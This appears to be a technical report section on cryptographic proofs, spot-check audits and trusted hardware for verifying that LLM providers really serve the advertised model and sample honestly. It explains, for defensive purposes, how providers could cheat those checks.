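Most of the computation in a forward pass is dot products, which multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992, lets a verifier check such a sum without computing it.

Suppose the provider has committed to the lists (2, 1, 3, 1) and (1, 4, 2, 3) and claims that their dot product is 15. It splits each list into halves and blends them by a variable t, taking (1 − t) times the first half plus t times the second. The blended lists are (2 + t, 1) and (1 + t, 4 − t), and their dot product is

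s(t) = t² + 2t + 6.

The provider sends this polynomial. Setting t to 0 gives the first half's contribution, and setting it to 1 gives the second half's, so the verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 6 + 9 = 15. The verifier then picks a random t, for example 5. The provider's lists become (7, 1) and (6, −1), and their dot product should be s(5) = 41, so the claim left to check involves two products instead of four.

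The next round works the same way. The provider sends the polynomial 42t² − 85t + 42, whose values at 0 and 1 are 42 and −1, which add up to 41. If the verifier picks t = 3, the polynomial's value is 165, and the two lists shrink to single numbers, −11 and −15. Their product is also 165, as required. The verifier then only has to confirm that −11 and −15 come from the committed lists. The commitment scheme lets it do this without seeing the lists in full.

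Suppose instead that the provider claims 16. It has to send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 16, such as t² + 3t + 6. At t = 5 this gives 46, but the blended lists still have a dot product of 41, so the provider now has to defend another false claim. Two different quadratic polynomials can agree at no more than two values of t, so the lie survives a round only if the verifier happens to pick one of those values. Sable's verifier picks from about 2^124. A sum with a million terms takes 20 rounds.

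The provider can avoid a live exchange by computing each challenge as a hash of everything it has sent so far. This is the Fiat–Shamir transform, and it lets anyone check the finished proof later. It also allows a form of grinding again, because a dishonest provider could keep changing its messages until the hash gives a favorable challenge. Solberg calculates a soundness error of 2^−103 per attempt, taking into account a small computational puzzle that slows each attempt. Even after 2^60 attempts, the chance of success would be at most 2^−43, or about one in nine trillion.

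### Lookup tables and softmax

Softmax needs exponentials, which are awkward to express with a few additions and multiplications. Sable instead uses a fixed public table that lists the correct output for every allowed input. The provider commits to the outputs it used and proves that each input-output pair appears in the table.

The proof compares two sums of fractions. Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 4, and the provider looked up 2, 4 and 2 again. It commits to how often it used each row. For any number Z,

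1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 2) = 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 4).

The left side has one fraction per lookup, and the right side has one per table row used, multiplied by the number of uses. The verifier picks Z at random after the provider has committed to its numbers. At Z = 10, both sides equal 5/12. If the provider had looked up 3, which isn't in the table, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 3). Whatever counts the provider chose, the two sides could then match at only a few values of Z. A series of sumchecks verifies the two totals.

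This method, called LogUp, also has a weakness in modular arithmetic. If a provider made exactly p lookups of the same forbidden value, their fractions would add up to zero modulo p and disappear from the sum. A proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B requires about 108 billion lookups, far more than p, so Sable splits them into 103 groups with fewer than p lookups each.

Softmax appears throughout the model because attention uses it to weight each earlier token. Sable subtracts each token's score from the highest score and looks up the exponential in a table, scaled so that the highest score gets 1,024. If two other tokens should have 0.5 and 0.1 times the weight of the highest-scoring token, the table gives them 512 and 102. The total is 1,638, and the shares are about 0.625, 0.313 and 0.062. Another table supplies the reciprocal needed for the division. The exponential table also prevents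 the provider from naming too low a score as the highest, because the difference for the true highest score would then be negative, and the table has no negative inputs.

### The draw and the ending

The sampler uses the same kind of table. In the sky example, the integer weights of *blue*, *grey*, *clear* and *pink* are 4,096, 2,458, 1,229 and 410, and the random value is 5,079. The provider has to prove that the weights before the returned token add up to at most 5,079 and that adding the token's own weight takes the sum above 5,079. *Grey* passes, since 4,096 ≤ 5,079 < 6,554. *Pink* fails because the weights before it add up to 7,783. Exactly one token meets both conditions. With greedy decoding, the provider proves that no other token has a higher logit and that any tie went to the token with the lowest number.

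Nearly all the computation goes into proving the logits, and proving the draw adds almost nothing. In a test with 16 generated tokens, switching from greedy decoding to temperature 1.0 added 304 lookups to the 108 billion already needed and had no measurable effect on the proving time.

The stopping rule requires the last token to be a stop token or to bring the reply to the maximum length, and it allows no stop token before the last. Without this rule, a provider could cut "The sky is blue, except at sunset" after "blue" and still have a valid proof.

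Together, these checks cover the probability, randomness and delivery claims for any reply the client receives, but the provider can still refuse to answer. Sable's policy also lacks the top-k filter, top-p filter and repetition penalty that many services offer, so a host that advertises top-p 0.95 would have to extend the system before it could prove its replies.

### From zkLLM to FlashProve

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on an A100 processor to prove one forward pass of Llama 2 13B over 2,048 tokens. The provider also had to commit to the model once, which took 986 seconds. The proof was zero-knowledge, so it didn't reveal the weights. However, it used approximations of softmax and similar functions and didn't specify exactly which integers the served model should produce.

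Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) focused on much smaller models in *zkGPT*. According to Solberg, their system produced a proof for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, in about 22 seconds on a 16-core processor. *NANOZK* (2026) instead produces a separate constant-size proof for each layer.

Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) present *DeepProve*, which covers all the generated tokens. They criticise zkGPT for covering only a single token and zkLLM for concentrating on individual components such as softmax. DeepProve checks the finished sequence because reproducing the generation loop inside the proof could make the proof's circuit grow with the square of the sequence length. It proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, so a 500-token reply from Gemma 3 would take nearly six minutes. Dividing the work among several machines raised the throughput to as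 much as 1,855 tokens per minute. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. The paper's abstract claims proof of a correct output sequence but doesn't mention random sampling.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which works on a much larger model. FlashProve is a zkSNARK, a zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to detect when a routing service substitutes a cheaper model or an attacker tampers with the tokens.

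FlashProve, which Solberg describes in detail, proves an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. The integer version starts from another party's 4-bit release of the weights. On one H100 processor, FlashProve proves a batch of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens each in 223 seconds, or about 111 tokens per second. Each proof is about 18.8 megabytes. The proof-checking language Lean has confirmed the mathematical proofs that the protocol accepts honest statements, rejects false ones and hides the weights, but the code that implements the protocol has only had ordinary testing.

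The speed of 111 tokens per second counts all the text the model reads. By default, each proof checks only one output token, the most probable one after the 1,024 tokens. For a single text, Merbaum and colleagues cite 58.8 seconds to prove that token and about 21 seconds to verify the proof. Proving 500 greedy tokens this way would take 21 batches, or about 78 minutes. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but its test is looser and doesn't require each token to be the most probable.

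FlashProve mainly supports the probability claim. According to Solberg, it doesn't check sampling, and a reply the provider cuts short passes as a shorter reply. In the sky example, an honest draw of *grey* would fail the default check because *blue* is more probable. The looser mode can accept less probable tokens, but it doesn't tie them to a seed, so a provider could grind seeds or use a secret key to choose among the acceptable tokens.

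The table compares the speeds of three systems. The last column shows the proving time divided by the number of tokens and by the number of parameters each token uses.

| System | Model | Tokens | Processor | Proving time | Picoseconds per parameter and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 30.2 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 0.56 |
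| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.69 |

Newer hardware accounts for part of the improvement since 2024. Sable's processor has 3.5 times as many general-purpose cores as the A100 and runs them faster. zkLLM and FlashProve also do extra work to hide the weights, but Sable does not.

### What a Sable proof costs

Solberg measured Sable on one RTX PRO 6000 GPU with three open-weight models. Verification used one core of an ordinary server processor. File sizes are in mebibytes (MiB), which are about 5% larger than megabytes.

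| Model | Text | Proving time | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Four texts of 4,096 | 253.1 s | 239.0 MiB | 26.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 tokens | 121.8 s | 165.1 MiB | 26.5 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 16,384 tokens | 668.7 s | 476.7 MiB | 55.8 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 tokens | 84.7 s | 106.2 MiB | 20.2 s |
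| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16,384 tokens | 265.7 s | 219.5 MiB | 29.5 s |

Each test used a long prompt and only 16 generated tokens, but the cost of a proof depends almost entirely on the total length. A short prompt with a long reply of the same total length should therefore cost about the same. At $2.50 per hour for the processor, the first proof in the table costs 6.4 cents. Running the integer model over the same text takes 1.86 seconds and costs about 0.13 cents.

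For Qwen2.5-32B, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on Solberg's own serving engine. That engine is slower than the best ordinary software, and proving takes about 90 times as long as running an 8-bit floating-point version of the model on SGLang. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar overhead for FlashProve, 70 to 95 times.

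Proving four texts together lowers the cost to 4.4 cents each because they share the work on the weights. But the proof reveals some values from every text in the batch, so combining different customers' requests would expose their prompts. One long text costs more to prove than four short ones of the same total length because attention work grows with the square of a text's length. A 16,384-token proof costs 28 cents, and an attempt with 32,000 tokens ran out of memory.

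The size of the proofs is a more serious obstacle than the price. Few chat users would download 135 MiB to check a few kilobytes of text. Solberg plans to solve this with recursion, in which the provider proves that it ran the verifier on the large proof and the proof passed, then sends only this smaller proof. He has built the part that handles hashing and estimates that the first layer of recursion would add about 10% to the proving work, but the rest doesn't exist yet. Until it does, he considers Sable a tool for auditors.

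In tests on small models, Sable's verifier rejected proofs made with different weights, proofs whose tokens didn't follow from the seed, and proofs with any one message corrupted. Unlike FlashProve, Sable has no machine-checked proof of its protocol, so its security depends on Solberg's written proofs and on the correctness of the code.

### Serving the integer substitute

Solberg measured how far the integer model departs from the released Qwen model by running both over a standard set of Wikipedia text and comparing their most probable next tokens. He also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal, which is lower for a model that predicts the text better. The last two columns of the table give scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

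| Model | Version | Same greedy token as the original | Increase in perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Original, 16-bit | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8-bit floating point | 95.5% | 0.7% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Sable | 86.3% | 8.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Original, 16-bit | – | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Sable | 82.4% | 6.6% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
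| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Original, 16-bit | – | – | 79.6% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Sable | 88.7% | 1.9% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

A provider can't serve the original Qwen2.5-32B and attach Sable proofs to its replies. The original and the integer model disagree about the most probable token at 13.7% of positions, or about 69 times in 500 tokens. If the disagreements were independent across positions, the original's greedy reply would differ from the integer model's top choice after about seven tokens on average, and no valid proof would exist for that reply. To offer proofs, the provider has to serve the integer model and tell customers that it does.

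The task scores fall by less than two percentage points, so the integer model is still useful. But it can behave differently in ways the scores don't capture. On the mathematics problems, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a rambling step-by-step style ("Okay, let's see..."), compared with 92 for the original. A valid proof shows that the integer model wrote the reply, but not that the original would have written something similar.

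Solberg traces about a third of the increase in perplexity for Qwen2.5-32B to the rounding of attention's inputs to 8 bits. The cause of the rest is still unknown. Using 12 bits for those inputs would remove 37% of the increase, but he estimates that proving would take 1.3 times as long for 4,096 tokens and 1.68 times as long for 16,384. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, a better choice of scaling factors removed about half the increase without lengthening the proof.

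FlashProve also proves an integer substitute for the 16-bit model. The substitute's most probable token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. These rates are lower than Sable's for Qwen2.5-32B, but the models and texts are different, and Solberg notes that FlashProve has no results on task benchmarks.

Maverick loses far less accuracy. Its client checks the matrix multiplications and recomputes the remaining steps itself. The client can return to floating point between multiplications, so the whole model doesn't have to run in integers. Merbaum and colleagues measured a change in perplexity of at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and 0.2% for Llama 4. But the client has to download about 6.9 gigabytes for a 500-token reply from Qwen3-32B, and it gets no compact proof to show anyone else.

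The integer model also affects the provider's speed. Solberg's engine generates 27.5 tokens per second when it serves one request at a time, slightly more than the 8-bit floating-point version on SGLang. With 32 requests of 4,096 tokens each, its overall throughput is 42% lower, mainly because it takes longer to process the prompts. A provider would have to take that loss on every request that might later need a proof, even if customers rarely ask for one.

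In return, the service has no numerical noise, so ordinary replay is exact too. An auditor with the weights and a similar graphics processor could run the integer model over a 4,096-token text in about 1.3 seconds and compare every token. That is faster than checking the proof, and the provider wouldn't have to compute one. For open-weight models, the proof therefore mainly helps people who can't run the model, and provides evidence that others can check later without repeating the computation.

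### Why the weights must be public

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, because each one reveals a small part of the weights. The provider treats a group of weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and commits to the polynomial's values at twice as many points as there are weights. For example, the weights 3 and 2 become 3 + 2x, and the provider commits to the values at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 5, 7, 9 and 11. This redundancy makes cheating easy to catch, because changing even one weight changes at least half of the values. The verifier asks to see a few of the values at random, and these leak information about the weights.

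However, any two of those four values are enough to work out both weights. Sable's groups contain about 8.4 million weights each, and every proof reveals 612 of the roughly 16.8 million encoded values, at new random places. After T proofs, a client who keeps them all has seen an expected fraction

1 − exp(−153T / 2^22)

of the values. This reaches one half after about 19,000 proofs, at which point the client can recover every weight by solving linear equations. A single processor that produced one 4,096-token proof after another would reveal the whole model in about 20 days. For an open-weight model, the leak does no harm.

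FlashProve hides the weights by adding randomness to its commitment, but the randomness runs out, so one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. Solberg plans to add zero-knowledge layers to Sable as part of the recursive proof. Closed weights would also require one extra proof per model that all the committed weights are within the allowed range, since outsiders couldn't check this themselves.

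Sable doesn't allow the hidden system prompts that many closed services use, and hiding the weights wouldn't change that. Song's FlashProve-Next is designed to keep such prompts secret and to prove ordinary floating-point inference rather than an integer substitute for it.

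## Can cheaper, partial proofs cover closed models in production?

A proof takes much less work if the provider commits to the whole computation and then proves only a few randomly chosen parts. Song's FlashProve-Next (November 2026) does this for closed models without revealing their weights or hidden prompts. The largest model it has handled so far with the intended number of checks has 0.6 billion parameters. Its formal guarantee applies only when a large share of the reply (by default, at least half) is wrong.

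### The chance of catching a wrong part

The provider can split the computation into parts, such as single layers or matrix multiplications, and commit to the inputs and outputs of each. After it has committed, a random challenge selects k parts. The provider then proves that each selected part's output follows from its inputs and the committed weights, which it can't do if the output is wrong.

If a fraction σ of the parts is wrong, one random check misses them with probability 1 − σ, and k independent checks all miss with probability (1 − σ)^k. The chance of catching the provider is therefore

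1 − (1 − σ)^k.

| Checks (k) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.9% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 99.9999% | 87.8% | 18.2% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 99.997% | 63.4% |
| 300 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 95.1% |

If a fraction σ of the parts is wrong, a verifier needs about 3/σ checks for a 95% chance of detection. If the provider runs a cheaper model, nearly every part is wrong and a handful of checks is enough. If it forces one token in a 500-token reply, one draw in 500 is wrong, and 100 checks of the draws find it only 18% of the time.

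### A test with 70 billion parameters

*Seal, Then Sample* reports a test with Llama 2 70B, divided into 163 parts. The provider always proves the first and last parts, which tie the computation to the prompt and the answer. It also proves three of the other 161, chosen at random. If exactly one of those 161 is wrong, each audit has a 3/161, or 1.86%, chance of selecting it. A 50% chance of detecting the same fault would require 37 independent audits, and a 95% chance would require 160.

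These figures describe the worst case. If half of the 161 parts were wrong, three checks would catch the provider about 87% of the time. A single wrong part also saves the provider little, because the provider has to recompute everything after it to keep the other parts consistent. But with a 1.86% chance of being caught, cheating is unprofitable only if the penalty is more than 54 times the gain, or 537 times if an auditor checks one reply in ten.

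The proof took 21 minutes to make and 46 seconds to verify, and the verifier didn't need the weights. Running the model took about 13.5 hours because an integer version of it ran on a single processor thread. The test allowed a context of only eight tokens.

Proving time depends mainly on the number of weights, so proving several requests together takes less time per request. With the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, proving twelve requests together took 15 seconds per request, compared with 99 seconds for one request proved alone. But all twelve share one random selection of parts, so they count as a single audit.

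The challenge that selects which parts to check has to come from outside the provider. Otherwise, the provider can keep altering its commitments until the selection misses the incorrect part. One attempt took 12.5 milliseconds with GPT-2 on a laptop and didn't require running the model again. An auditor's nonce or a public beacon prevents this search if the provider registers its commitments first. The provider must also register only one set per request, or it could register many and use whichever one passes the check once the beacon value is known.

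This system isn't suitable for closed models yet. It covers only greedy decoding, its proofs can leak information about the weights, and they apply to an integer version of the model rather than the original. For TinyLlama, the two versions agreed on the most probable token at only about 85% of positions.

### Checking random paths

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the verifier recomputes only a few activations. The provider commits to every activation in a Merkle tree, and the verifier picks one value in the output layer at random. The provider opens that value, the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them, and the verifier recomputes the value. The verifier then picks one of those activations and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the prompt.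 Checking isolated activations would work less well, because similar models differ mostly in their later layers.

For Llama 2 7B, the provider needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a full proof on the same machine. The evidence for one path is about 3.4 megabytes and takes 12 milliseconds to check.

In exchange, the protocol guarantees less. A provider counts as dishonest only if its output distribution is more than some chosen distance from the correct one. Suppose the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, and the limit is 0.1. The cheaper substitute in the sky example gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10 instead of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The distance is exactly 0.1, so the substitute would count as honest. The path also starts from the model's output layer, so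 the protocol doesn't check which token the provider drew.

Anchuri and colleagues' theory covers only a provider that runs a different model and commits to that model's real activations. They also tried to forge activations for Llama 2 7B, and none of about 3.5 million path checks came close to a match. They leave security against arbitrary cheating open for language models. If a provider alters one activation in a layer of 4,096, checking a single random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching it.

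The openings also reveal weights, so a closed provider couldn't use the protocol as it stands.

### Hidden prompts and hidden reasoning

FlashProve-Next uses a zero-knowledge proof to hide everything that a closed provider wants to protect. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts, sampling rule and sampling key. It then serves replies with floating-point software that records the inputs and outputs of every matrix multiplication and attention step. After each reply, a background program commits to this record, and a challenge selects the parts to prove. Anyone with the published commitment, the request, the reply and the proof can check the result on an ordinary processor.

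The proof shows that the committed hidden prompt was part of the model's input, without revealing its text. Hidden reasoning tokens count as generated tokens, so a provider can't leave the reasoning to a cheaper model. To change the hidden prompt, the provider has to publish a new commitment. But an instruction to favour a sponsor would still pass every check if the provider had committed to it, and users wouldn't see it.

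The challenge selects from three pools: computation on the input, computation for the generated tokens, and the draws. Separate pools are necessary because a long prompt can account for most of the computation. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, generation accounts for only about 5% of it. If there were a single pool and a provider generated the whole reply with a cheap model, only about 5% of its work would be wrong.

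### Allowing for rounding

Sable and the original FlashProve prove integer substitutes for the model's floating-point calculations, while FlashProve-Next accepts floating-point results that fall within calculated limits. It checks each operation separately, starting from the recorded inputs, so rounding errors from earlier operations don't accumulate. Rounding to the 16-bit format used in Song's tests can change a value by up to one part in 256. If the exact result is 3, the proof has to accept any value from about 2.988 to 3.012 to allow for this rounding alone.

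Song derives the limit for each operation from its number format and inputs. A single fixed tolerance would sometimes reject honest results, for instance when large numbers nearly cancel and leave a small remainder. Those rejections would also leak information about the hidden activations, because the provider's ability to produce a proof would depend on them.

In tests on two small models, none of 392,928 honest operations exceeded its error limit. A later test of about 1.85 million matrix operations on five models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, also produced no false rejections. But a default setting in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, produced errors up to 39 times the limit in some of the matrix multiplications that process the prompt. The provider therefore has to use more precise sums. It also has to use 32-bit logits, and the two changes together reduced throughput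 by 1.2% to 2.7%.

The limits were tight enough to expose quantization. In a simulation with Qwen3-0.6B, every matrix multiplication with 8-bit weights failed its check.

Skipped layers were harder to catch. In one test, a provider skipped half the layers and saved 38% of the computation, but only about 0.01% of the operations counted as wrong, because some operations are trivially correct when their inputs are all zero. To fix this, Song also counts an operation as wrong if any operation leading into it, up to three steps back, is wrong. The paper reports the resulting share of wrong operations as 38% in the text but 98.7% in a table, and only the second figure exceeds the default threshold of 50%.

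The final result may be wrong even if every operation stays within its limit. *Seal, Then Sample* cites a construction by Or Zamir in which small deviations at each layer steer a network's final output.

### Proving the draw

For each selected token, the proof recomputes the logits from the committed weights and the recorded final activations, then applies the committed sampling rule. The random values come from the sampling key, a client nonce and a nonce that the provider picks.

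The rule combines the two standard sampling methods. It divides the vocabulary into groups of 32 tokens, picks a group by Gumbel-max, and picks a token within the group by inverse-CDF sampling. With groups of two in the sky example, *blue* and *grey* would form a group with probability 0.80. Within it, *grey* would have a probability of 0.375, so its overall probability would still be 0.30. For a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, the proof has to cover 4,748 Gumbel values instead of 151,936.

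The proof accepts any token that logits within the rounding limits could have produced, which gives the provider a little room to choose. Song estimates this room at about 0.25% with 32-bit logits and a temperature of 1. By Song's formula, a provider that wanted *pink* could get it accepted in at most about 5.1% of draws instead of 5%. With 16-bit logits, the figure would be between 7% and 12%, so the scheme requires 32-bit logits.

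The provider's nonce leaves a larger gap. It is meant to stop a client from learning about the logits by reusing its own nonce, but the provider can try many nonces and keep the reply it prefers. Song excludes this form of seed grinding from the guarantee. The provider could not do this if it had to commit to its nonce before seeing the client's.

The first version also doesn't support custom temperature or top-p values, top-k filtering or log probabilities. Some of the newest closed models already reject changes to the sampling settings, so those services would lose little.

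### What the thresholds allow

Song's guarantee assumes that a dishonest provider computes the challenges itself and can try 2^64 of them. The chance that such a provider ever gets a bad reply accepted is at most 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. A reply is bad if at least half of the computation in either pool is wrong, or if at least half of the tokens break the sampling rule. With 105 checks per pool, a bad reply passes any one attempt with probability at most 2^−105, so the chance that at least one of 2^64 attempts succeeds is at most 2^−41. The rest of the 2^−40 bound covers other errors. The three pools require 315 checks in total.

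The guarantee doesn't cover anything below those thresholds. A provider could replace 249 tokens of a 500-token reply, and the statement it has to prove would still be true. Song says such a reply could pass every time.

The checks are stricter than the guarantee, because the proof fails if any selected token is wrong. A provider that replaces some tokens therefore has to keep trying until the challenge selects none of them. FlashProve-Next also has a mode in which the client or an auditor supplies the challenge after recording the provider's commitment, so the provider gets only one attempt. This mode needs 51 checks per pool to meet a weaker target. The table applies the detection formula to both modes.

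| Tokens replaced | Average attempts needed if the provider computes the challenge (105 checks) | Chance of detection with an outside challenge (51 checks) |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 5 × 10^30 | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 64,000 | 99.5% |
| 1% | 3 | 40% |
| One in 500 | 1.2 | 10% |

In either mode, a provider could edit a single word with little risk of detection. Song accepts this limitation because the scheme mainly targets providers that cut costs. Stricter thresholds are possible, but lowering them from 50% to 10% raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and the proving work by a factor of about 6.6.

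The checks also leave providers some ways to save computation. Song estimates that a provider could design a cheat around the checks that skips 92% of the work on a prompt while only about 4% counts as wrong. Nobody has measured how badly this would damage the replies. With long contexts, a provider could also ignore earlier tokens that barely affect the result. In Song's test on Qwen3-4B at 32,768 tokens, this could save at most 33% to 37% of the computation, with changes no larger than rounding errors. Practical savings would probably be smaller, because a provider would need to know in advance which tokens it could ignore.

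### What Song measured

Song produced proofs for whole replies from two small models.

| Model | Checks | Processor | Total proving time | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 315 | RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12.0 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 153, outside challenge | RTX 6000D | 570 s | 8 MiB | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | RTX 6000D | 273 s | 8 MiB | 7.2 s |

The first test covered 152 tokens, including a hidden prompt, 116 tokens of hidden reasoning and a visible answer of ten tokens. Proving took about 1,000 times as long as generating the reply. The one-time proof that the weight commitment is well formed took another hour. The test also traced errors back only one step instead of three, so it gave weaker protection against skipped layers than the full design.

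The second test used a faster proof system and a better processor, and proving took about 103 times as long as inference. Song hasn't finished the mathematical proof that this faster system hides the weights. In the third test, the software handled a model with 4 billion parameters but didn't provide useful assurance. Only two of the six checks covered the draws, so they would have only a 75% chance of catching a provider that replaced half the tokens.

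For a 30-billion-parameter model, Song proved only selected matrix multiplications. The proof required making the relevant weights public and did not link the multiplications to the model's reply. The claims about larger models and long contexts are estimates. Song expects a proof for a 32,768-token context to be about as large as the first one in the table, because it would use a more compact way of committing to earlier tokens, but hasn't built a proof for a context that long.

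Recording the computation slows the service even when nobody asks for a proof. With Qwen3-4B, throughput fell by 1% for a single short request and by 13% for eight requests with long contexts.

With this much overhead, a provider can't prove every reply. If proving a reply takes about 100 times as much computation as generating it, then proving one reply in a hundred takes as much computation as generating all of them. Song therefore suggests that providers commit to every reply but prove at most 1% of them.

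*IMMACULATE* also relies on proving a small random sample of replies. Suppose a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests, and a proof exposes a dishonest reply 1% of the time. Each audit has a 0.1% chance of detecting the cheating, so about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching the provider. This works for a large service because the number of audits doesn't grow with traffic, and the prototype reduced throughput by only about 1%. But the auditor's requests have to look like ordinary ones. Auditing a sample of customers' replies, chosen after the provider has committed to them, would avoid that problem.

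Neither calculation protects a particular customer. A provider that altered one reply in a million would almost never face an audit of that reply.

### What a weight commitment does not show

A closed provider makes its own commitment, which fixes one set of weights but doesn't show that they belong to the advertised model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) concludes that even a valid proof against committed private weights doesn't show that a model of the advertised size did the computation.

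Anchuri and colleagues assume that someone computed the commitment correctly at the end of training. For a closed model, that would require a trusted party with access to the weights.

Without such a party, customers can still judge the committed model by its benchmark results. An evaluator can ask for proofs with the model's benchmark replies, and customers can check that their own proofs refer to the same commitment. This makes it much harder for a provider to run a good model for evaluators and a cheaper one for everyone else. Anchuri and colleagues describe a similar deception, fairwashing, in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and serves users a biased one. The evaluator's results apply only to the committed weights and prompts, so the evaluator must repeat the tests whenever the provider changes either.

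## What does trusted hardware add, and whom must one then trust?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates, so that even the machine's administrator should be unable to read or change what runs there. A provider that runs its model in a TEE can give each client signed evidence of which software is answering. The provider can keep the weights secret and serve the model unchanged, with a slowdown of only a few percent on well-configured recent hardware. But clients have to trust the chip makers, and in 2025 researchers forged such signed evidence using the kind of physical access that many providers have to their own servers.

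### From start-up to reply

For a large language model, the TEE usually consists of a confidential virtual machine on the main processor and one or more graphics processors (GPUs) in a matching mode. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe such a system, built from Intel's TDX technology and NVIDIA's GPUs. A typical session has five steps:

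1. The virtual machine starts, and the processor hashes the software it loads. This hash, the measurement, comes out differently if the operator has changed any of that software.
2. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's own operating system never holds. The GPU starts in its confidential mode, and the hardware also encrypts data on its way between the processor and the GPU, or between GPUs.
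3. The processor signs a report of the measurement with a key that Intel has certified, and the GPU produces a similar report under NVIDIA's authority. These signed reports are the attestation.
4. The client verifies the signatures and compares the measurement with the value that the provider or an auditor has published.
5. The virtual machine creates an encryption key in its protected memory and includes the public half in its report. The client uses this key to encrypt the session, so only the machine that made the report should be able to read the prompt and answer it.

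In Intel's version of the fourth step, an online service verifies the processor's report and forwards the GPU's report to a service run by NVIDIA. NVIDIA also supplies a program that verifies GPU reports locally. A client needs the software itself to work out which measurement to expect. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's counterpart to TDX, lists an open-source tool that calculates this measurement.

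The client checks the software instead of the tokens, so it doesn't need a copy of the model or have to allow for numerical noise, although noise still affects the replies.

### What the measurement has to cover

Most of these steps exist to protect data, and a service can complete all of them without providing any evidence of how it samples. To support the claims about probability, randomness and delivery, the measurement has to cover everything that affects the reply.

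| Part of the service | What the operator could do if the measurement omits it |
|---|---|
| Weights and number format | Serve a smaller or more heavily quantized model |
| Serving code | Replace the sampler with one that uses a secret key |
| Sampling settings and hidden prompt | Change the temperature or favour certain words |
| Source of random numbers | Choose the seed or try several |
| Code that handles the finished text | Edit the reply, shorten it or draw another |

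The processor's start-up measurement usually doesn't cover a large model's weights, which can take up hundreds of gigabytes and which the serving software reads from disk later. The provider can therefore put the expected hash of the weight files into the measured software, which won't run if the files don't match. If the model is open-weight, anyone can compute that hash from the download. For a closed model, Cai and colleagues suggest that a constant hash can identify the model, so clients can tell if the provider switches models. As with the commitments in the previous section, the hash doesn't show that the model was the advertised one to begin with.

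Settings are easier to overlook, because operators often pass them to the serving engine as start-up options. If the measurement covers the engine and the weights but not these options, the operator could change them without changing the attestation. For example, adding 2.944 to the logit of *pink* would raise its probability in the sky example from 5% to 50%.

Even a complete measurement only identifies the code and doesn't show that it samples correctly. The bug that dropped the most likely token from some of Anthropic's replies was in code the company had deployed on purpose, so if those servers had supported attestation, their reports would have been valid throughout. Somebody therefore has to read the source code and check that the server runs a program built from it. A reproducible build makes the second check possible, because anyone who compiles the published source gets exactly the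 same bytes, and so the same measurement. Without a reproducible build, a provider could publish the source of an honest sampler and run a different program.

With a complete measurement and a reproducible build, an auditor can find dishonest sampling by reading the source code, even when no test of the replies could detect it. One example is the keyed sampler that Christ and colleagues designed, which is undetectable from its output. The auditor has to trace where the random values come from, since an innocent-looking program could read its "random" seed from a file that the operator controls.

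A provider that won't publish its serving code could show it privately to an auditor, who would then sign the approved measurement. Clients would also have to trust the auditor. The provider doesn't control all of the software, however. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a study by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, describes the systems behind NVIDIA's confidential mode as complex and proprietary, which makes them hard for outsiders to examine.

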